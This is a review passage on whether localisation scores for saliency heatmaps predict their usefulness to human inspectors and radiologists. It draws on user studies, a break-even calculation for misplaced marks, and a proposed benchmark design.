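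## Whether localisation scores predict usefulness to people

If localisation scores predicted how much a heatmap helps people, a factory or hospital could choose a method from a benchmark table without testing it with inspectors or radiologists. Few researchers have measured both localisation and usefulness to people on the same maps. Müller reviewed 68 user studies and found that automatic scores typically disagreed with results from people, and that the choice of attribution method had surprisingly little effect on performance.

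### Automatic scores and human accuracy

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people recruited online to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw each photograph with the classifier's label and its confidence, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw Grad-CAM attribution maps, and a third saw maps made with extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. A fourth group saw maps from a program that marks the most prominent object in any photograph without using the classifier. The fifth group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

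| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, everyday photographs | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People did about as well on everyday photographs with Grad-CAM as with a map that ignored the classifier, or with no map. They were significantly less accurate on dog breeds with extremal perturbation maps than with the confidence score alone.

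These averages come from a test set in which two thirds of the labels were wrong, many of them on images altered to fool the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered everyday photographs to match how often each kind of case occurs naturally, people with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those with the best heatmap 88.8%. The same maps can therefore appear useless or helpful depending on the mix of cases.

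Nguyen and colleagues tested whether localisation predicted people's accuracy, using 150 correctly labelled photographs from each collection. They scored each map by IoU, by hit rate and by whether its box had an IoU above 0.5. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the correlations with accuracy were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.15. IoU had the highest correlation but accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on the dog breeds, and for extremal perturbation on both collections, all the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

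The study's design probably lowered the correlations. On average, only about two people saw each combination of image and map. If the true accuracy on an image is 80%, the standard error with two people is 28 percentage points, which would hide much of any real relation. Nguyen and colleagues also measured people's accuracy with the map rather than their improvement over the confidence score alone, so easy photographs got high values whether or not the map helped.

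The heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right. Someone who can already see the bird in a photograph learns nothing about its species from a red patch over it. This is another, more basic reason to expect a weak relation between localisation scores and usefulness in this task.

### The best scores and the most helpful map

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three attribution methods, Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, on seven automatic scores and on what people could do with the maps. Guided backpropagation traces positive gradients back to individual pixels, and its maps tend to show the edges of objects.

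The participants were 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 categories, such as "ostrich", they looked at three photographs, each with its map, and estimated how often the classifier recognised that category. They then predicted which of six further photographs the classifier would classify correctly.

| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
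|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map's total inside the object's box | Higher | 39% | 44% | 41% |
| Deletion area | Lower | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Insertion area | Higher | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Average error in people's accuracy estimates, in points | Lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| People's wrong predictions for single photographs | Lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic measures, including localisation, but people estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, which scored worst on localisation. The differences between the groups were small. Grad-CAM's advantage in accuracy estimates was statistically significant against both other methods, but its advantage in predictions for single photographs was significant only against LIME.

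Within a single method, better localisation went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, but LIME showed no significant relation. When the share of a map's total inside the box was 10 percentage points higher, people's estimates were about 1.4 points closer to the truth with Grad-CAM and 1.8 points closer with guided backpropagation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from only 12 categories, and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between categories. Differences between categories could therefore explain some of the relation. For example, a category of large, easily recognised objects might have both well-placed maps and a predictable classifier.

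Better results on several other scores went with worse estimates, as with insertion area for LIME. Kares and colleagues conclude that automatic scores can't replace user studies. Their experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods was better than having no map. The task was also closer to a developer's job of assessing a model than to an inspector's job of judging an item.

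### People and a network looking at the same fragments

A more direct test of whether a method selects useful regions is to hide everything else. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues blacked out all but the most important 5% of each of 60 photographs. They chose that 5% in four ways: from the eye movements of 25 people, from regions those people drew by hand, and from a classifier's Grad-CAM and XRAI maps.

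In the harder of two experiments, 24 people read a category name, saw a fragment and said whether the two matched. A wrong name always came from a similar category, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Source of the fragment | Objects (lighthouses, windmills) | Rooms (offices, dining rooms) | Landscapes (deserts, wheat fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
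| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawn by hand | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

The hand-drawn regions resemble the annotations in a localisation benchmark. For objects, people made more than three times as many errors with Grad-CAM's fragments as with the drawn ones, because Grad-CAM often showed the base of a lighthouse or windmill instead of its more distinctive top. For rooms, Grad-CAM's fragments were as good as the drawn ones. A close match to the drawn region therefore matters more when one particular object gives the answer, and scratches and nodules are closer to that case than to rooms.

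The researchers then gave the same fragments to the classifier and checked whether the right category was among its five best guesses. For objects, it succeeded with 80% of the hand-drawn fragments, 50% of XRAI's, 35% of those from eye movements and 30% of Grad-CAM's. Testing only the network would have shown just a slight advantage for the eye-movement fragments over Grad-CAM's, although people made almost four times as many errors with Grad-CAM's.

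An inspector sees the whole part as well as the heatmap, so these error rates don't measure how useful either method would be at work. Müller and colleagues note that they did not include a comparison without explanations, because people would obviously do better with the full photograph.

### What people say about a map and what they do with it

Asking experts for their opinion is easier than testing their decisions. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, asked seven radiologists about heatmaps for distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases. The classifier was 94.8% accurate on MRI images. The study covers only five maps because a senior radiologist had outlined the diseased muscle on only five images. On average, 30% of a map's total value fell inside the outline, with a range of 6% to 80%.

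These scores depended heavily on who drew the outline. The map that scored 80% against the senior radiologist's outline scored from 0% to 84% against the seven participants' outlines.

Most of the radiologists thought the maps had limited diagnostic value. They complained that the maps highlighted areas outside the relevant muscle and were "too generic", and none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Their comments didn't closely follow the scores. One radiologist called a map that scored 14% "fairly useful", while the map that scored 80% drew complaints about stray highlights and incomplete coverage.

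Five of the seven radiologists distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it, even though it was right about 19 times in 20. Their doubts about the maps seem justified, because blurring the most highlighted areas first changed the model's output hardly more than blurring the least highlighted first. But a poor map is weak evidence that the model's answer is wrong. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues did not ask the radiologists to diagnose patients with and without the maps, so we can't tell from their opinions of the maps whether the maps would have helped or misled them.

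Ratings can also rise without any evidence of better decisions. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven displays that explain AI outputs, each with and without a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the texts raised the average rating for understanding how the model being explained works from 3.61 to 3.96, and for trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The largest gain in understanding, 0.53 points, was for a circuit-board anomaly map from the Siemens experiment.

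Nobody had to decide whether the board was faulty, so the higher ratings could reflect understanding or only reassurance. The text beside the circuit board also mentioned how much heatmaps had improved inspectors' balanced accuracy in that experiment. This gives people a reason to trust heatmaps in general, but it doesn't help them judge whether this one is right. Truss and colleagues recommend adding tests of whether people detect errors and when they rely on the AI.

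By contrast, Kares and colleagues found that people's performance differed between the three attribution methods, but their satisfaction with the maps and their trust in the classifier did not differ significantly.

People's opinions can be informative when they have just done the task and are asked a specific question. After the fragment experiments, 32 participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each fragment showed its category. For objects, hand-drawn fragments averaged 9.7, XRAI's 8.6 and Grad-CAM's 6.7. Ranking them by error rate gives the same order. The participants were judging what they could see in a picture, which is easier than judging whether they understand a model.

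### When misplaced marks cancel the benefit

The chocolate-mould experiments allow a rough calculation of how good localisation has to be. In the first experiment by Müller and colleagues, boxes on the fault cut errors by 14.3 percentage points compared with the verdict alone, and boxes elsewhere on a faulty mould added 10.2 points. If q is the share of marks on faulty items that are misplaced, the gain and the loss cancel out when

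(1 − q) × 14.3 = q × 10.2

q = 14.3 ÷ (14.3 + 10.2) = 0.58

Boxes would therefore stop reducing errors once about 58% of the marks on faulty items were misplaced. In the second experiment, the gain was 30.8 points and the loss 24.8, which puts this threshold at 55%. The actual share was about 18% in both experiments, so boxes reduced errors on the faulty moulds that the AI flagged by about 10 points in the first and 21 in the second.

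A break-even point of 58% corresponds to a hit rate of 42%. If the same threshold applied to chest X-rays, Grad-CAM's hit rates on CheXlocalize would be well above it for enlarged hearts (90.3%), slightly below it for collapsed lungs (39.2%) and far below it for lung lesions (29.0%). But the two kinds of miss differ, because the researchers never put a wrong box next to the faulty chocolate bar, whereas a heatmap that peaks just outside a nodule counts as a miss and may still lead the radiologist to it.

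### Why the break-even point will move

The break-even figure of 58% is extrapolated from experiments in which 18% of the marks were misplaced, and it assumes that people would react to each mark in the same way however often the marks were wrong. Earlier research on visual cues found that people rely more on reliable marks, so a rare misplaced one does more harm. If the loss from a misplaced mark rose from 10.2 to 20 points, the break-even point would drop from 58% to 42%. If more than half of the marks were misplaced, people might learn to ignore them, which would reduce both the gain and the loss.

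The calculation also treats all missed faults as equally serious. Suppose a heatmap marks large stains correctly but marks the wrong place when the fault is a hairline crack, and missing a crack is five times as serious as missing a stain. The loss then counts as 5 × 10.2 = 51 points, and the break-even point falls to 22%. Chest X-ray heatmaps may have this problem, since they are least accurate for small lesions.

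Real defects are also much rarer than in the experiments, where an empty box was as likely to appear on a faulty mould as on a sound one. If 10 of 1,000 circuit boards are faulty, an AI that flags 95% of the faulty boards and 5% of the sound ones, and misplaces 18% of its marks on faulty boards, will put about 50 marks on sound boards and fewer than two on intact areas of faulty boards. An inspector who finds nothing at the mark and passes the board will be right about 97% of the time. The inspector would therefore learn to stop searching at that point, and this habit is what makes misplaced marks harmful.

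### Why localisation still matters

The chocolate-mould experiments are a strong test of whether localisation matters to people, because only the position of the box changed, while its appearance and the AI's verdict stayed the same. In the second experiment, when a faulty mould was shown with a box, people made errors in 1.9% of trials if the box was on the fault and 54.1% if it was not. This difference is far larger than the weak correlations found by Nguyen and colleagues would suggest.

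The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the contrast. The chocolate faults were hard to find but easy to recognise once found. In the dog photographs, anyone could find the dog, but few people could name its breed.

The chocolate-mould experiments distinguished marks on the fault from marks clearly away from it, but did not test how closely a mark followed the fault's outline. They therefore give no reason to expect inspectors to work better if a method's IoU rose from 0.6 to 0.7 or its AU-PRO rose by half a point. For tasks that depend on searching, a measure that separates hits from clear misses is more likely to predict usefulness.

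### What a benchmark of usefulness would record

A benchmark of usefulness would need to compare two groups of people working on the same images, one that sees the AI's score with a heatmap and one that sees only the score. Comparing the groups' accuracy on each image would remove the effect of image difficulty. A third group could see heatmaps from other images, to control for the possibility that any heatmap might increase trust in the AI.

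Researchers would then report results separately for faults the AI marked correctly, faults it marked in the wrong place, faults it missed, false alarms, and sound items it passed. A single average can hide a large loss in one group, and it changes with how common each group is. The table applies the error rates and times for each kind of case in the first chocolate-mould experiment to 1,000 moulds, of which only 10 are faulty.

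| Result per 1,000 moulds | Verdict only | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Sound moulds rejected | 36.6 | 31.7 |
| Inspection time | 45 minutes | 39 minutes |

In the experiment, boxes reduced the overall error rate by 5.6 percentage points. If one mould in a hundred were faulty and people behaved the same way, the reduction would be only 0.6 points, from 3.9% to 3.3%. Most of that would come from people rejecting fewer sound moulds, but the differences on sound moulds in the experiment were not statistically significant. The evidence that boxes save time is stronger, since people were significantly faster on sound moulds.

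Whether these differences matter depends on what each mistake costs. A factory could compare the two conditions by calculating

total cost = missed faults × cost of a miss + sound items rejected × cost of a rejection + time × cost of labour

If a missed fault costs the same as a needless rejection, boxes save the equivalent of about six needless rejections per 1,000 moulds, excluding labour. If a missed fault costs 100 times as much, they save the equivalent of about 86. No benchmark can set these costs for every factory or hospital, but it can include the counts of missed faults and needless rejections so that each can apply its own costs.

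Nguyen and colleagues also used this reweighting, which corrects the arithmetic but doesn't account for how people's behaviour changes with the defect rate. Someone who finds a fault in two of every three moulds may search differently from someone who finds one in a hundred. At least part of the test therefore needs a realistic defect rate, which takes a lot of work. At the circuit-board rates above, collecting ten misplaced marks on faulty boards would take nearly 6,000 boards, or about eight hours of inspection at five seconds each. Researchers could divide the boards among several inspectors, but they would also need many people to judge each of the rare images. If true accuracy is 80%, having 20 people judge each image instead of two cuts the standard error from 28 percentage points to 9. Other researchers could then check which localisation scores predict how much people improve.
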